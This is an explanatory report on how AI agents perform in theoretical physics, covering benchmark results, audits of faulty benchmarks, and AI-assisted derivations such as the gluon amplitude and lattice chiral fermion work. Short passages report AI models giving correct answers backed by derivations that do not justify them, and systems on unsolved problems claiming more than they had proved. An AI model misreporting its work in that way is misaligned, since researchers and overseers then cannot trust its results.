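These tests could also include puzzles that do not need a new theory. In the 1840s, Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off its predicted path, and astronomers found that planet, Neptune, in 1846. In 1859 he proposed another unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but he was wrong, because the discrepancy came from an error in Newton's law of gravity. An AI that proposed a new law of gravity for both puzzles would be right about Mercury but wrong about Uranus.

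## Tests on research problems with known answers

By October 2026, the best AI agents could do nearly any calculation in theoretical physics that an expert could state precisely and finish in about a day. They did far worse on questions nobody had yet answered.

### Fifty unpublished problems

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for problems related to current research. Each answer had to be easy to check, hard to guess and unpublished. Contributors sometimes used results from their notes, but more often they changed a calculation from one of their recent papers so that the published answer no longer applied.

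These are "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a known technique gives a new but unimportant result. Without AI, a world expert would typically need a day or less to solve one, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer. About half of the 50 problems concern quantum fields, particles or gravity. The rest cover subjects such as fluids, glasses and microbes.

Each agent received only the question and had eight hours for most problems. It attempted the whole set once with web search and once without.

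| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without | Cost per problem with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 (98%) | 46 (92%) | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 (92%) | 46 (92%) | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 (68%) | 31 (62%) | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 (54%) | 25 (50%) | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 (42%) | 26 (52%) | About $1.80 (flat-rate plan) |

With only one run each, differences of a few problems mean little. Even a score of 49 out of 50 is consistent with a true success rate of about 90%. GLM did worse with web search largely because it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems.

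Astra and Opus did nearly as well without web access, although many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the literature.

### The black-string problem

One of the problems is to find a "Page time". A black hole is entangled with the Hawking radiation it gives off, and the Page time is when this entanglement stops growing. Theorists care about the Page time because it bears on whether information that falls into a black hole can get out.

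The problem is set in an imaginary four-dimensional spacetime that contains a black string, which is a black hole stretched along one direction. The spacetime ends at two walls called branes, each tilted at an angle of π/10 from the vertical. In models like this, theorists can calculate entanglement from geometry, because it is proportional to the area of the smallest suitable surface. Two surfaces compete. One runs from a fixed place on the boundary to a brane, and its area stays constant. The other passes through the black string's interior to the matching place on the far side, and its area grows with time because the interior stretches. The smaller area counts, so the Page time is when the two are equal:

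A_interior(t_Page) = A_brane

An expert would solve the problem in four steps:

1. Find the paper in which Andreas Karch, Suvrat Raju and others solved a five-dimensional version.
2. Rework its equations for four dimensions.
3. Solve them on a computer. The equations become infinite at the ends of the surface, so the program has to start slightly away from an end, guess a slope, see where the surface finishes, and adjust the guess until it finishes in the right place.
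4. Compare the areas and read off the time.

Raju, who helped run the test, needed about a day for this, even though he had co-written the original paper. Astra and Opus solved the problem when they had web search. Gemini and GLM used the paper's formulas but failed to adapt them from five dimensions to four. Without the web, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek calculated the lengths of curves when they needed the areas of surfaces.

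### How the experts' own errors came to light

Physicists can write the same formula in many ways, which makes formulas hard to mark automatically. Chandra and colleagues therefore turned every answer into numbers. In one question, they asked how fast hypothetical particles called axions turn into light inside a material. In the final version, they specified the material's properties and asked for the rate at two axion masses. They sometimes also supplied quantities the solver didn't need, so the list of inputs would not give away the method.

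At first Astra seemed to have solved nearly 90% of the problems, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. When the team showed Astra the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, Astra's responses pointed to mistakes in the experts' work instead. The experts checked their solutions and corrected subtle errors, and Astra's answer proved right in every disputed case.

Astra's arguments could have swayed the experts, but the experts were able to redo the calculations. A more serious problem is that nobody had the same reason to recheck answers on which Astra and the expert agreed. Two separate mistakes are unlikely to produce the same long decimal, but if a published formula was wrong, the expert and a model that had memorised the paper could both have copied the error.

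Some contributors had used AI tools while solving their problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that answers leaked into a model's training data. The disputed cases also help address this concern, because where the expert's answer was wrong, Astra can't have copied its correct answer from the expert. Leakage will be a bigger worry for later models, since the problems are now public and one solution has appeared in print.

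In the problem Astra missed, the agents saw a picture of a curve and had to find a differential equation that produces it, with at most five terms and round coefficients. No agent solved it. Chandra and colleagues admit that the intended answer partly plays on the question's wording, but they kept the problem because researchers also have to work backwards from imprecise data. Going from a curve to an equation is a small version of going from observations to a law. It is a pity that the test included only one such problem, because one example can't show much.

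### Why older tests gave low scores

Scores on a benchmark called CritPt had suggested that AI was much worse at research physics. Epoch AI describes the benchmark as 71 unpublished challenges at the level of a first research project, which received an average of more than 40 hours of expert review each. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored only 32.3% on the 70 challenges in use.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, checked CritPt and five other benchmarks. The team, mostly from Yale University, began with 250 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers that had been marked wrong, taken from four of the six benchmarks. In 143 cases the question or the official answer was faulty, and in 95 the marking software had rejected a correct answer. Only 12 were real errors by the model.

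On a question about the tension in a rope, the model answered P/(3√6) and the official answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the software gave the model no marks. Another question was how long an electron took to reach a detector. It gave no distance or speed, but the official answer was 33 nanoseconds.

The figure of 12 is less certain than it looks. The reviewers were PhD students who saw an AI-generated review before making their own judgement. Two students reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed about 56. In 22 of those, one student blamed the model. Even if the model was at fault in all 22, the tests would still be at fault in more than 200 of the 250 failures.

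The team had to audit CritPt differently because its official solutions are secret. Physicists worked out their own answers to 56 of the challenges and judged 21 of the questions faulty. One question, about the energy of a magnetic system, left out a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four. The physicists repaired 19 of the faulty questions and dropped the other two. They also found five errors by the model.

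| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol, original score | Questions | Corrected score | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 83.0% | 100 | 92.1% | 82 |
| PHYBench | 26.5% | 100 | 90.2% | 87 |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% | 100 | 94.6% | 74 |
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 202 | 78.7% | 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 50 | 87.2% | 49 |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 70 | 87.5% | 54 |

The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because they cover different questions. For HLE-Physics, the team dropped 86 faulty questions, all of which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in an earlier run, and did not look for faults in the questions the model had passed. Removing 86 failures from 202 questions would raise a score of 47% to about 82%, even if the model's answers stayed the same. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model had often solved the dropped questions correctly and was marked wrong because the official answer was wrong.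 Dropping faulty questions was reasonable, but the corrected score covers only the questions that remained.

The number of attempts, the marking and the reference answers for CritPt also changed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 audited challenges with their original wording, so the repairs to the wording don't explain most of the rise. According to the audit, the main cause was the marking. Access to tools such as code execution may also have helped, but it is hard to tell how much without the official solutions.

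The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* compares the original 32% with a corrected 94.4%. The 94.4% counts a challenge as solved if any of four attempts succeeded, whereas the 32% is an average over attempts.

GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining errors often came from not answering the exact question. One problem asked for the sum of three numbers associated with particle diagrams. In all four attempts, the model found the right numbers, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals instead. On another problem, it used a rule about the centre of mass to work out where the fragments of an exploding projectile would land. The rule relates the positions of all the fragments at a single moment, but they can land at different times.

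### Right answers with wrong derivations

*LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, ranging from hard graduate exercises to easy research problems. Twelve models scored above 95%, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 75. GPT-4o, from May 2024, solved 57%. Software could confirm only 51 of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers, so its score also depends on an AI judge, Claude Opus 5, which approved the other 24.

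Weaker models mostly used the wrong physics. Strong models rarely did, but they sometimes made calculation errors or replaced the correct result with a more familiar one. Kimi K3, for instance, derived the right expression for a charge, then multiplied it by e to match the usual textbook definition, although the question specified a different one. Gemini 3.1 Pro made a similar mistake in the invented worlds when it reverted to the real law of motion.

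Liu and colleagues also had Opus 5 check whether the derivations supported the answers. On average, 7.2% of a model's correct answers came with a derivation that did not justify them. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an expression that implies a constant value of 2, appealed to "careful sign tracking", and then gave the correct formula, which is not constant. It had probably memorised the result. The rate was 20–40% for Meta's older Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models. A low rate matters in research because a model cannot make up for a bad derivation by recalling the answer when the problem is new.

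### Changed conditions

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, tested whether models can detect when a known argument stops working. Of their 106 problems, 63 require deriving a published result. The other 43 change a condition in a published paper and require working out what follows. One of these starts with formulas that hold when two solutions of an equation merge, then changes the condition so that four merge at once. The old formulas no longer hold, so the solver has to derive new ones.

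A problem counts as solved only if every part is right. GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the five models, solving 68% of the published derivations and 74% of the changed problems without tools. Qwen3.7-Max solved 52% and 19%. The two sets contain different problems, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Qwen3.7-Max relied more on results it had already seen. The test did not include Astra.

Search and algebra software raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the changed problems to 79%. Zhang and colleagues counted the errors in answers from all five models:

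| Kind of error | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 123 | 67 |
| Missing or unsupported argument | 74 | 50 |
| Faulty derivation | 28 | 16 |
| Wrong concept | 70 | 75 |

The models were also allowed different amounts of computation in the two settings, so the tools may not account for all of the improvement. Still, it makes sense that algebra software would catch a wrong coefficient but not a wrong assumption.

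### Unsolved problems

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI systems 82 problems that appeared to be unsolved, 46 in mathematics and 36 in physics. The systems could work for up to 12 hours without web access. There was no answer key, so four AI models judged whether each submission was a complete solution.

Astra solved 14.0% of the problems on average across the four judges, and the other systems solved 2.4–7.0%. The judges disagreed considerably. GPT-5.6 Sol, which comes from the same developer as Astra, accepted 15 of Astra's solutions, while two of the other judges accepted nine. All four could also have missed a subtle error, so physicists and mathematicians would need to check the proofs before anyone treats them as results.

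Linus Pauling estimated the disorder that remains in ice at absolute zero. One problem was to determine whether his estimate becomes exact on abstract networks as each point gets more neighbours, however large the network is. Astra gave a limit on the error that did not depend on the network's size, and all four judges accepted it. Qwen3.8-Max proved only a case in which the network's size was tied to the number of neighbours.

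Partial progress like Qwen's was common. On average, the judges credited Astra with a solution or a meaningful advance on 84% of the problems. Many attempts fell short because the system checked a finite number of cases and claimed a general result, or left a necessary step unproved. In some attempts, the system also claimed more than it had shown, which is a serious fault when nobody knows the answer.

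The gap between 98% and 14% doesn't measure the difference between calculation and insight, because nearly all the problems are different and more than half of the unsolved ones are mathematics. But Ansari and colleagues got a similar result when they tried agents on several open problems in theoretical physics. The agents fully solved none of them and made much less progress than similar agents had made in mathematics.

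### Which stage of research the tests measure

All these tests begin after someone has chosen a theory and a question, so they measure only the third of the five stages of discovery, working out consequences. They do not cover recognising a puzzle, writing down a new theory or testing one by experiment. They also measure understanding poorly, because an agent earns marks for the exact answer, whereas de Regt's criterion for understanding is being able to see roughly what will happen without calculating. The changed problems in PHYRD come closest to testing this, because the solver must work out which arguments still hold.

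Chandra and colleagues use this gap to explain why agents haven't led a breakthrough in theoretical physics. Physicists have to build a theory, ask the right question about it and turn that question into a calculation before there is anything for an agent to solve. When a problem proves too hard, good researchers find an easier one that is still interesting, and current agents are bad at this. Agents asked to suggest problems also tend to dwell on details that people find dull. Chandra and colleagues say these are impressions from experience, which they can't quantify and which other researchers may not share.

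Another possible reason is that agents have been this good for only a few months. In preliminary results that Raju presented in September, leading models had solved only about 60% of the problems. A breakthrough in fundamental physics may also need data that nobody has. The benchmarks can't show how much each reason matters.

An agent that calculates this well could have shortened some delays in the history of physics. A check costing a few dollars might have caught Dancoff's 1939 mistake in quantum electrodynamics. It would have helped Weinberg less, because in 1967 he needed to see that his equations described a different force from the one he was studying.

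## AI-assisted calculations and proofs within accepted theory

In 2026 physicists used AI systems to obtain several new results within accepted theories. In the project with the clearest timings, an AI model took about 12 hours to prove a formula, and people then took a week to check the proof and write it up. People chose all the problems, and in most cases the authors included employees of the company that made the model.

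### The gluon amplitude

Gluons are massless particles that carry the strong force. Each has a helicity, which is plus if its spin points along its direction of motion and minus if it points against it. Physicists calculate gluon amplitudes by adding up Feynman diagrams, each representing one way the particles could interact. At tree level, the simplest approximation, they include only diagrams without closed loops.

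Even at tree level, the number of diagrams grows quickly with the number of gluons. Four gluons need 4 diagrams, six need 220, and ten need more than ten million. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found that when exactly two of the gluons have negative helicity, the sum simplifies to a single short expression. Theorists have looked for similar simplifications ever since, partly because they hope simple answers will lead to a better formulation of the theory.

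A single-minus amplitude has one minus gluon, and all the others are plus. According to the standard argument, it is zero at tree level for more than three gluons:

1. Each gluon has a polarisation vector, which describes how its field oscillates. Every term in the amplitude contains each of these vectors exactly once.
2. The amplitude is a plain number, so each polarisation vector must form a product with another vector, either a second polarisation vector or a momentum.
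3. Physicists can choose a reference direction for the polarisation vectors without changing the amplitude. With only one minus gluon, they can choose it so that the product of any two polarisation vectors is zero.
4. Each of the n polarisation vectors therefore needs a momentum to pair with. Momenta enter only at the points where gluons meet, and a tree diagram supplies at most n − 2 of them. At least two vectors have no partner, so every diagram gives zero.

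The loophole is in step 3. The momentum of a massless particle splits into two factors, λ and λ̃. The convenient choice of reference direction involves dividing by ⟨1a⟩, which is zero when the λ of the minus gluon (gluon 1) lines up with the λ of plus gluon a. That choice is then impossible, and the argument fails. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) shows that the amplitude can be nonzero when the gluons are "half-collinear", meaning that all their λs line up but their λ̃s need not.

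No collider could produce half-collinear gluons. In ordinary spacetime λ̃ is determined by λ, so if the λs line up, the λ̃s do too, and all the gluons move in the same direction. The two factors are independent only if the momenta are complex numbers, or if spacetime has two dimensions of time and two of space. Theorists often use both as mathematical tools, so the result is useful to them. The old argument still holds for generic momenta, and *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) repeats it and mentions the half-collinear case as an exception.

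The open problem was to find a formula for any number of gluons. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), the human authors worked out the cases up to six gluons by hand, and the answer for six had 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these answers for the case in which the minus gluon comes in and all the others go out, noticed a pattern, and proposed a general formula. An internal OpenAI model then arrived at the same formula and proved it after working for about 12 hours.

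The formula is simple enough to try out. Each gluon a has a number z_a that gives the direction of its λ̃. Conservation of momentum makes z₁ the average of all the outgoing gluons' z values, weighted by energy. If z̄_m is the same kind of average for gluons 2 to m only, then the amplitude, apart from standard factors, is the product of these terms for every m from 2 to n − 1:

½[sign(z_m − z_{m+1}) + sign(z̄_m − z₁)]

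Each term is half the sum of two signs, so it can only be −1, 0 or 1, and the same is true of the whole product. Suppose that one gluon turns into three with equal energies and z values of 1, 2 and 6, which makes z₁ equal to 3. Physicists calculate a separate amplitude for each order of the gluons, and the order changes the answer:

| z₂, z₃, z₄ | Term for m = 2 | Term for m = 3 | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
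| 1, 2, 6 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1, 6, 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2, 1, 6 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The simplification was probably a bigger contribution than the guess. For six gluons, GPT-5.2 Pro turned 32 terms into a product of four brackets. Many physicists who saw the simplified answers for three, four, five and six gluons would have guessed the rest. The proof is also fairly short. It shows that all but one of the terms in a standard step-by-step calculation vanish when only the minus gluon is incoming, and that the remaining term equals the formula.

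The human authors checked the formula by hand against the Berends–Giele recursion, the step-by-step method that builds large amplitudes from smaller ones. They also confirmed that it behaves correctly when one gluon's energy goes to zero and when the gluons are relabelled in various ways. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that the group spent a week breaking down the solution, checking it by hand and writing the paper.

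Two of the five authors, Alexandru Lupsasca and Kevin Weil, work for OpenAI, and Andrew Strominger of Harvard finished the project as a guest of OpenAI. American and British public funders and the Simons Foundation also supported the academic authors.

### Gravitons and higher loops

In March, the same five people published a sequel, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026). They found that half-collinear amplitudes also exist for any number of gravitons in self-dual gravity, a simplified theory that is much easier to handle than general relativity and does not by itself solve quantum gravity.

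The result may resolve a puzzle about this theory. Roger Penrose solved its classical version about fifty years ago and found a rich set of solutions. Tree amplitudes should contain the same information as the classical solutions, yet theorists thought these amplitudes were zero for more than three gravitons. The half-collinear amplitudes could contain the missing information.

As with gluons, a long expression becomes short when one particle comes in and the rest go out, with some further restrictions on their directions. For five gravitons, the full calculation has 44 terms, but under these conditions it reduces to:

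([21] + [31] + [41]) × ([32] + [42]) × [43]

Here [ij] measures how far λ̃ for particle i is from being parallel to λ̃ for particle j. Guevara and colleagues derived the general version in two ways. One starts from the three-graviton amplitude and uses a symmetry to add gravitons, which requires some unproved assumptions. The other uses a version of the Berends–Giele recursion and doesn't need those assumptions, so their agreement is a good check.

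The AI systems' contribution is harder to identify here than in the gluon project. The paper credits GPT-5.2 Pro and an internal OpenAI model with a significant role at every stage, but doesn't attribute the main formula to either. OpenAI said that checking and writing took up most of the project. The dates are consistent with this, because OpenAI announced on 13 February, at least two weeks before the paper appeared, that GPT-5.2 had helped extend the gluon result to gravitons.

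Both results are at tree level. Physicists get more accurate answers by including diagrams with closed loops, but each extra loop adds a great deal of work. In quantum electrodynamics, the five-loop correction to the electron's magnetic moment involves 12,672 diagrams. Anthropic has reported a nine-loop amplitude calculation. At nine loops, a realistic theory has far too many diagrams to add up one by one, so physicists usually study simplified theories in which symmetry fixes much of the answer.

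### Gravitational waves from cosmic strings

Cosmic strings are hypothetical threads of energy that may have formed in the early universe. A closed loop of string would vibrate and give off gravitational waves at a basic frequency and its multiples. Interest in cosmic strings has grown since astronomers timing pulsar signals found evidence of a background of gravitational waves, because the strings are one possible source.

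For one simple kind of loop, the power at the Nth multiple depends on an integral over all directions in space. The integral contains two copies of this function:

f_N(t) = [1 − (−1)^N cos(Nπt)]/(1 − t²)

Here t is the cosine of the angle between the direction of the waves and one of two axes of the loop. At t = 1 and t = −1, the top and bottom of the fraction are both zero, which makes the integral awkward to calculate. Earlier attempts, including one that also used AI, had produced only partial answers, such as an approximation for large N.

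In *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery*, Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2026) gave the problem to Google's Gemini Deep Think model inside a search program. For each step, the model wrote a formula and a short piece of code to evaluate it. Software compared the result with a very precise numerical value of the integral and sent any errors back to the model. The software rejected more than 80% of the roughly 600 candidates. Once the model had found a working method, the researchers told it to avoid that method and look for another, and they ended up with six working methods.

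The neatest method writes f_N as a sum of Gegenbauer polynomials, a family of functions whose standard weighting factor is 1 − t². This factor cancels the denominator of f_N, and the difficulty at t = ±1 disappears. The average value of f_N between −1 and 1, for example, becomes an integral that physicists have long had in their tables:

½ ∫₀^{2πN} (1 − cos x)/x dx

At first this method gave an exact answer only as an infinite sum. A researcher then opened a new session with a larger version of Gemini, supplied the earlier results, and asked it to check and simplify them. The model added a missing factor to one of the other methods, then used that method to turn the infinite sum into a finite one.

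Brenner and colleagues claim in their abstract that the AI system solved the problem "autonomously", which is too strong. They describe the last step as a handoff between a person and an AI system. People also chose the problem, wrote the search program and decided when to ask for another method. All three work at Google Research, and two also have university posts.

### A paper calculated and written by Claude

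The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz gave an AI system a larger share of the work in *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did all the calculations and numerical analysis and wrote the manuscript under his supervision. Schwartz is the only author, so this is the only paper here without a company employee as an author.

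The calculation concerns collisions between electrons and their antiparticles that produce quarks and gluons. The C-parameter describes the shape of the resulting spray of particles. It is 0 if they all move along one line and 1 if they spread out evenly in all directions. For three massless particles it is:

C = 6(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃)/(x₁x₂x₃)

Each x is a particle's energy divided by half the total energy, so the three add up to 2. C is largest when the particles share the energy equally, which makes each x 2/3 and C 3/4.

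A collision can have a C above 3/4 only if it produces at least four particles. The simplest approximation therefore predicts that the number of collisions drops abruptly to zero at C = 3/4. The next approximation is worse because it predicts a spike that becomes infinite as C approaches 3/4 from above. Physicists remove such spikes by resummation, adding up the largest terms from every order of approximation. In the 1990s, Stefano Catani and Bryan Webber did this for the very largest terms.

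Claude's task was to include the next largest terms as well. Schwartz and two colleagues had already developed a method for doing this with similar measures of shape, but the C-parameter needed some new functions. The results agreed with simulations from EVENT2, an established program. The results have limited practical use for now, because few collisions have a C-parameter near 3/4.

Schwartz has described catching errors that Claude made. At least two small ones remain in the version dated 7 January 2026. To show that C is largest when the three energies are equal, the paper maximises only the numerator of the fraction. The conclusion is correct, because the whole fraction happens to peak at the same point, but the argument doesn't establish it. Just below, the text puts the three particles in the xz-plane and then lists momenta that lie in the yz-plane.

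Neither slip affects the results. The first is the kind of unsupported derivation that Liu and colleagues found behind some of the LLMs' correct answers. Even experts can easily miss such an error, because they already know the answer is right.

### Chiral fermions on a lattice

The most important of these results concerns the definition of the Standard Model. Physicists usually calculate with the model by starting from a simple approximation and adding corrections. This works very well when forces are weak, but it doesn't fully define the theory. The theory can be defined completely on a lattice, which replaces continuous spacetime with a grid of points. Wilson had done this for the strong force, but nobody had done it for the whole Standard Model.

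The obstacle is that the weak force acts only on left-handed particles. Matter particles such as electrons and quarks are fermions, and physicists call a theory chiral if its forces treat left-handed and right-handed fermions differently. On a lattice with spacing a, the usual way of calculating a slope replaces a particle's momentum p with:

sin(ap)/a

For small p this is almost equal to p, as it should be. But the sine is also zero at p = π/a, where the lattice theory has a second massless particle that does not exist in nature. In four dimensions, each component of momentum can be 0 or π/a, so one fermion becomes 2⁴ = 16.

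Wilson got rid of the extra particles by adding a term proportional to (1 − cos ap)/a. The term is zero at p = 0 and 2/a at p = π/a, so the unwanted particles become very heavy on a fine lattice and drop out. But it also mixes left-handed and right-handed fermions. In the 1990s Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger found a method, now called overlap fermions, that keeps the two kinds separate.

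Overlap fermions have a different problem. The force fields determine which fermion fields count as left-handed. For each arrangement of the force fields, the calculation leaves a phase undetermined (a complex number of size 1 that multiplies the result). Physicists have to add up the results for all possible arrangements, so they need a consistent rule for choosing the phases. The phase has to change smoothly as the force fields change, respect the theory's symmetries, and return to its starting value whenever the force fields return to theirs.

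Martin Lüscher found such a rule around 1999 for forces of the same type as electromagnetism. His method gradually shrinks the force's potential to zero, and it requires the field strength to stay small throughout. The method fails for the weak and strong forces because their field strength has two parts. Multiplying the potential by s multiplies one part by s and the other by s². Suppose the two parts are 1 and −1, so they cancel. At s = ½ they become ½ and −¼, which add up to ¼, so shrinking the potential has increased the field strength from 0 to ¼.

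In *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*, Nathaniel Craig (2026) compares the fermions on a series of lattices, each with a third of the previous spacing, instead of shrinking the potential. Each comparison gives a correction to the rule for the phases, and the corrections add up to a finite total. He then shows that the phase returns to its starting value around every closed loop.

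Craig proposed this strategy and revised it over several rounds with GPT-6 Astra and outside experts. Astra led the work on the final proof and wrote it up, and Craig rewrote much of the text. The lattice theorists Maarten Golterman and Yigal Shamir gave advice and asked critical questions throughout the project. The paper is more than 110 pages long, including appendices.

A proof of that length is hard to check by reading, so Craig and his colleagues proposed other tests, which Astra carried out:

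- Astra translated the mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step, and Lean accepted the proofs.
- It worked through a similar problem in two dimensions, where it could calculate some of the phases directly and compare them.

Craig also reports a second derivation, which starts from a simple reference case and agrees with the first to the extent physicists would expect. A weak point of the Lean check is that AI agents reviewed whether the formal statements matched the intended mathematics.

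The best outside evidence for Craig's conclusion came in November, when Edward Witten credited him with finally overcoming the difficulties and described a simpler approach in *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions* (Witten, 2026). Witten smooths the force field on the lattice into a continuous one, then applies an existing formula for fermions in a continuous field. Because he never puts fermions on the lattice, the sixteen copies do not appear. His paper makes Craig's conclusion much more credible, though it doesn't verify Craig's proof line by line.

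It also suggests that the answer could have been found some time earlier. Witten notes that Hsu published the same variant while Witten was writing, and that several earlier proposals were roughly similar, including one by Gerard 't Hooft. The main ingredients of Witten's version were already in the literature. Einstein, similarly, already had what he needed for general relativity in 1912, although in this case several people had seen parts of the answer.

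Neither version is ready for use in simulations. The standard technique, Monte Carlo sampling, treats the weight of each field arrangement as a probability, but with chiral fermions the weights aren't all positive. Craig also leaves open whether the theory has a proper limit as the lattice spacing goes to zero.

Craig lists affiliations with both OpenAI and the University of California, Santa Barbara. In February, OpenAI had quoted him, as a Santa Barbara professor, praising the gluon paper as "a glimpse into the future of AI-assisted science".

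### Where the time now goes

The model took twelve hours to prove the gluon formula, about 7% of the seven and a half days spent on the proof, the checking and the paper. A faster model would have saved at most half a day unless it also sped up the checking and writing.

The two figures leave out the time people spent choosing the problem, spotting the loophole and working out the first cases by hand. That work could easily have taken longer than everything that followed. OpenAI's statement about the graviton project is consistent with the gluon timings, but it comes from the same group, so it is not really independent evidence.

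Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026) write in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* that an argument an AI system generates in minutes may take experts days to check. They offer this as a general observation, not a measurement. It fits the gluon project reasonably well and Craig's project even better, because Craig's project needed outside experts, a formal proof and a second derivation.

Checking was much quicker for the cosmic string integral, which has a definite numerical value, so software could reject nearly 500 wrong candidates without anyone reading them. A computer can also easily test the gluon formula for any particular number of gluons, although that can't prove it for every number. Craig's result is much harder to check this way, because no single number would show that a rule for choosing phases works for every possible field. AI will probably save the most time on problems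 where a computer can recognise a wrong answer.

Suppose a calculation used to take nine weeks, and checking and writing took one. By the bottleneck formula, an AI system that did the calculation instantly would make the project ten times faster. But if the physicists trusted the system's work less than their own and spent three weeks checking it, the project would be only about three times faster. AI can shorten the checking too, as Astra did by writing the Lean proofs, but somebody still has to make sure the formal statement describes the right physics.

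### How far to trust these reports

The published cases were selected for success. A company has little reason to announce that its model spent 12 hours on a problem and made no progress, and physicists rarely write papers about failed calculations. If physicists' own projects succeeded as often as Astra's attempts on OpenProblemBench, 14% of the time, there would be about six failures for every success.

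Researchers also choose problems that suit the tools. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study, told OpenAI that he had long thought computers might be able to find simple formulas, and that the gluon problem seemed especially suited to AI. The cosmic string integral was just as suitable, because it could be stated precisely and checked numerically.

Company involvement matters more for claims about how much the AI did than for whether the results are true. Anyone with the right training can test the gluon formula, and Witten did not need to trust OpenAI to assess Craig's result. But outsiders can't reconstruct the AI's contribution from the final paper, and they can't repeat the experiment when the model is internal, as it was for the gluon proof. The word "autonomously" in the cosmic string abstract is an example of how such claims can become exaggerated.

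Nobody measured how long people would have taken without AI, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. Schwartz knows the field well and can estimate how much time he saved, but he did the project only once. Arkani-Hamed said he had been curious about processes like those in the gluon paper for about fifteen years. Most theorists thought the answer was zero and had no reason to try, so the problem would not necessarily have taken fifteen years of work.

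The lattice problem is the strongest case for AI having saved physicists time. Many specialists had worked on it for decades, and Craig cites about sixty papers on other approaches. But Witten and Hsu quickly found a simpler version, so it is hard to say how much longer physicists would otherwise have needed. Craig's announcement may have helped them by showing that the problem had a solution.

For a fair comparison, researchers could list open calculations in advance, assign them at random to teams with and without AI, and publish every outcome, including the hours spent on checking. This would be expensive, and the teams without AI might be hard to recruit. A cheaper option would be for physicists to announce each AI-assisted project before starting it, which would at least show how many fail.

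## AI-assisted claims on open foundational problems

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that theories like those in the Standard Model are mathematically sound in four-dimensional spacetime. A month later the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who works at OpenAI, posted *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (2026), a preprint proposing a quantum theory of gravity. The central part of the October claim is probably right, but it doesn't solve all of the prize problem it addresses. The theory of gravity is unconfirmed, and critics say some of its most important steps are assumptions.

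### What it means for a theory to exist

The Yang–Mills theories of the strong and weak forces agree very well with experiment, but physicists nearly always use approximations to calculate with them. Mathematicians want to know whether an exact theory underlies the approximations.

A quantum field theory "exists" in this sense if someone has constructed it and proved that it satisfies a list of axioms. The best-known list, the Wightman axioms, requires roughly that:

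- the laws are the same for all observers in uniform motion
- there is a state of lowest energy, the vacuum
- probabilities are never negative
- measurements can't affect each other if light has no time to travel between them

In March, *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) presented a Lean translation of the proof that a free field in four dimensions satisfies a similar list of axioms. This is the easiest case, because the particles of a free field never interact. Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten wrote in their official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, quoted in the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, that nobody knew of an interacting theory in four dimensions that met any reasonable set of axioms.

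The usual way to construct one has four steps:

1. Put the theory on a lattice with spacing a, inside a box of size L. Everything is then finite.
2. Shrink a to zero, adjusting the coupling along the way.
3. Let L grow to infinity.
4. Prove that the result satisfies the axioms and that its particles interact.

The last step matters because an interacting theory on a lattice can become a free one as the lattice spacing shrinks. In 2021 Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved that this happens to a simple theory with one field in four dimensions. Yang–Mills theories should avoid this because of asymptotic freedom, which keeps the force weak at short distances.

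Tadeusz Balaban, a mathematical physicist at Rutgers University, worked on the second step in the 1980s, and OpenAI's proof builds on his techniques. Witten told The Economist, in an article Mint ran as *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. If he is right, the problem lacked labour more than a new idea for thirty years, and AI can supply labour. Witten calls the proof "a very important milestone" but doubts that it will change how physicists work.

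### How the claim relates to the Millennium Prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists in infinite four-dimensional spacetime and has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. OpenAI claims to have proved only existence. Witten guesses that a proof of the mass gap is "pretty far off", because nobody has done for it what Balaban did for existence.

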